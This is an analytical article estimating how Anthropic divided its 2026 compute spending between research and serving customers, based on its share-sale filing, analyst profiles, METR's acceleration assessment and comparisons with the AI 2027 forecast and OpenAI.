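Most of the evidence on OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 came from leaks. For 2026, there is a public filing from its main rival, Anthropic, which published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a planned share sale. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.3 billion it spent in the same period of 2025.

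Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its spending on compute. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. That fell to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7B | $3.4B | $1.40 |
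| Second quarter | $11.6B | $5.6B | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0B | $9.9B | $1.72 |
| First nine months | $33.2B | $18.8B | $1.77 |

These figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the amended filing. The one exception is the first-quarter compute cost, which is the first-half total minus the second-quarter cost. Sacra warns that the last column does not show gross margin, because the compute expense covers more than serving customers.

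It is less clear how far the filing separates research from serving customers. Downing reports that it splits the first-half compute bill, with less than a third estimated to go to serving customers. The wording doesn't show whether Anthropic made that estimate or someone worked it out from other lines of the filing. Sacra's profile gives only the combined expense. The figures for revenue and total compute are firmer, and they already rule out some splits.

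### What the totals allow

Serving customers cannot have cost more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. In the second quarter that bill was 48% of revenue, so the serving margin was at least 52%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 28% for the first quarter and 42% for the third. The true margins must have been higher, because some of the compute went to R&D.

Each possible margin implies a product share, using the formula (1 − m) × R / C:

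| Serving margin | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | First nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 83% | 69% | 71% |
| 70% | 42% | 62% | 52% | 53% |
| 80% | 28% | 42% | 34% | 35% |

Over the nine months, R&D took more than half of compute only if the margin was above 72%. Each ten-point increase in the margin lowers the product share by about 18 points.

For 2025, the same formula gives an upper limit on the product share, because Anthropic's revenue was smaller than its compute bill. In the first nine months of that year, it had revenue of $2.5 billion and spent $4.4 billion on compute. If revenue covered the cost of serving all users, including free ones, products took at most 58% of compute and R&D at least 42%. On the same assumption, R&D took at least 60% in the first quarter.

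### Whether the margin was above 80%

If less than a third of first-half compute served customers, serving cost Anthropic less than $3 billion. On revenue of $16.3 billion, its serving margin would have been above 82%. That is well above the 2025 margin of its closest competitor, OpenAI, which was 36% with free users included and 66% without them.

Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gave a much lower estimate of the second-quarter gross margin, about 44%. That implies costs of $6.5 billion, about $0.9 billion more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, including research. Either the estimate was too low or PitchBook also subtracted costs other than compute, such as fees to sales partners. Either way, the 44% figure cannot be used as the serving margin in the formula.

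Anthropic's mix of customers is one reason to expect it to have a higher margin than OpenAI. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay by usage. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for 74% of revenue in that period. With this mix, Anthropic probably spends a smaller share of its revenue than OpenAI does on serving people who pay nothing.

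Serving models also gets cheaper with each generation. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes a threefold fall per generation as normal. Rao has an interest in presenting the business as efficient. Customers receive part of the saving, and Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

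Sales through cloud companies complicate all these calculations. Customers can buy Claude from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. If a partner runs Claude on its own chips and pays Anthropic part of the proceeds, Anthropic gains revenue without a matching compute expense. If a fifth of second-quarter revenue arrived this way, the minimum margin on the rest would fall from 52% to 40%, and a 70% margin on the rest would imply a product share of 50% instead of 62%. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models raised the same problem for 2024.

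A product share between a third and a half seems most likely for the first half of 2026. The lower end is based on Downing's report. The upper end allows for a margin of about 73%, still well above any reported for OpenAI.

### The expensive third quarter

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% while its revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributes this to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's compute costs. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the amended filing's statement that this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

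The filing doesn't give the exact premium for short-term compute, but a moderate one would be enough to explain the change. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the $5.0 billion spent on it bought as much as $3.3 billion would have under long contracts. At long-contract prices, the total bill would then have risen 47%, the same as revenue. This assumes Anthropic bought little short-term compute in the second quarter.

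Anthropic says it buys such capacity when demand is high, which suggests that much of it served customers. If so, the serving margin fell in the third quarter, and comparing quarters along one row of the table above doesn't show that products lost share. If the margin fell from 80% to 75%, for example, the third-quarter product share would be 43%, slightly higher than in the second quarter.

The seller was probably SpaceX, whose accounts list an unnamed "Customer B" that paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter. Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At full delivery, the two SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total third-quarter bill. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in early 2027.

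Anthropic may protect research from such shortages more firmly than OpenAI did in March 2025, when OpenAI borrowed research capacity to generate images. According to Podcast Digest, Rao said that Anthropic has a minimum level of compute for model development and will not go below it even if customers become harder to serve. Rao gave no figure, so the remark is evidence of the company's priorities but not of how it divides its compute.

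Anthropic has also committed to far more compute. Sacra puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. About $214 billion of the total depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or on contracts that one side can still end. The share sale would help pay for these commitments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a price range of $70 to $78 for 801 million new shares, which would raise about $59 billion at the midpoint, or six times the third-quarter compute bill. The compute contracts do not fix how Anthropic will divide the chips between research and products.

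### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI has not yet published a comparable filing, and Parekh expects its share sale in 2027. Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of its spending. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $16.7 billion in 2025 to about $50 billion in 2026.

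OpenAI has not disclosed how it will split that amount. If it kept the roughly even division of 2025, R&D would get $25 billion, three times as much as the year before. Its internal forecasts are a poor guide to the actual split, since its mid-2025 forecast overstated R&D's share by about eight percentage points. Forecasting training and serving costs two years ahead would involve much more uncertainty about demand.

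Even less is public about the other three developers that Epoch AI tracks: Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI developer inside SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each uses for R&D and inference combined, without a public split between the two. All three belong to larger groups with other businesses. Google trains and serves its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it has no bill from a cloud provider that could become public.

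Epoch AI counts the compute a developer uses, whoever owns it, and SpaceX's chip rentals show why. SpaceX builds its own models but also rents chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the rentals as a way to earn money from idle capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the deals at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Counting those chips as SpaceXAI's would overstate its research compute and understate Anthropic's total.

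### Compute for automated research

Anthropic is trying to develop the kind of automated research that AI 2027 expects to raise R&D's share of computing power in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models help build better ones. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

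METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

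METR may have given too little credit to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by a language model, summarises a post that makes this argument with a simple model:

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a company gains most by also doubling the compute for their experiments. Progress then doubles, but 45% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the compute. The post says METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and it reassigns 36 of those 80 percentage points to compute, leaving 44 for AI. The argument is weaker if extra compute gets more expensive as a company buys more, as Anthropic's third-quarter figures suggest. By the post's calculation, METR's 80% would be right if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of the amount bought.

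If the post is right, automation increases the demand for research compute, as AI 2027 assumes. But the split between research and products need not change. Anthropic's total compute spending quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so R&D could have kept the same share while its spending quadrupled too.

Anthropic has published one direct measurement, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which also proposed that companies report how they allocate compute. During the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

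AI 2027 forecasts that research automation will take 4% of all compute in 2026, or about 6% of R&D compute. Anthropic's 12% is twice that, and is also higher than the 7% that the forecast implies for late 2027. The categories may differ, though, because the forecast's category covers only the inference that runs AI researchers, whereas "AI-driven" work could include experiments that AI agents start. Anthropic's figure also comes from one week in July, which may have been unusual.

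Counts of agents are a poor substitute for such a measurement. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. But an hour of agent work can use very little compute. In a biology project that Sacra describes, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or roughly 3 tokens per second each, while each automated researcher in the AI 2027 scenario produces 430 tokens per second.

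### How AI 2027's figures for 2026 compare

Anthropic's accounts are close to Dean's 2026 forecast for the leading company, even though Dean based it on OpenAI. The last column assumes the fourth quarter only matches the third, which is probably too low.

| | AI 2027 for 2026 | Anthropic, first nine months | Anthropic, full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $45B | $33.2B | $50B |
| Compute spending | $30B | $18.8B | $29B |
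| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.50 | $1.77 | $1.75 |

The forecast gives R&D 70% of compute and products 28%, which requires a serving margin of 81%. Downing's figures, less than a third for products and a margin above 82%, fit this well. This agreement depends on the serving margin, which is the least certain number in Anthropic's accounts. If the margin were 70%, products would have taken 53% of compute over the nine months, and the forecast would be off by about 25 points.

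OpenAI fits the forecast less well. With an even split, its R&D share would be 20 percentage points below the forecast, but its R&D spending would be $25 billion, more than the $21 billion forecast.

Both companies are probably behind the forecast when measured in chips. In the forecast, $30 billion pays for an average of 4 million H100e, or $7,500 each for the year. OpenAI seems to have paid around $18,000 each in 2025. Even at half that price, about $9,000, Anthropic's $29 billion would buy about 3.2 million. Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100e in May 2026, so a fleet of 4 million would have been a fifth of the total.

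Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued for the AI Futures Project that companies should regularly report how they use compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Soon afterward, in November 2026, Dean returned to compute allocation in a policy proposal with Larsen, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It gives a hypothetical example of such a report, with 68% of compute going to R&D, 19% to serving customers and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 7% idle. The numbers illustrate the format and do not revise the 2025 forecast, though the product share is close to the 20% that AI 2027 assumed for early 2027.

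Their categories show how estimates based on Anthropic's accounts can overstate R&D. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the total leaves idle chips and misuse classifiers in the remainder, along with R&D. If Anthropic had as much of both as in the example, and the remainder were 67% of the total, R&D would be only 56%.
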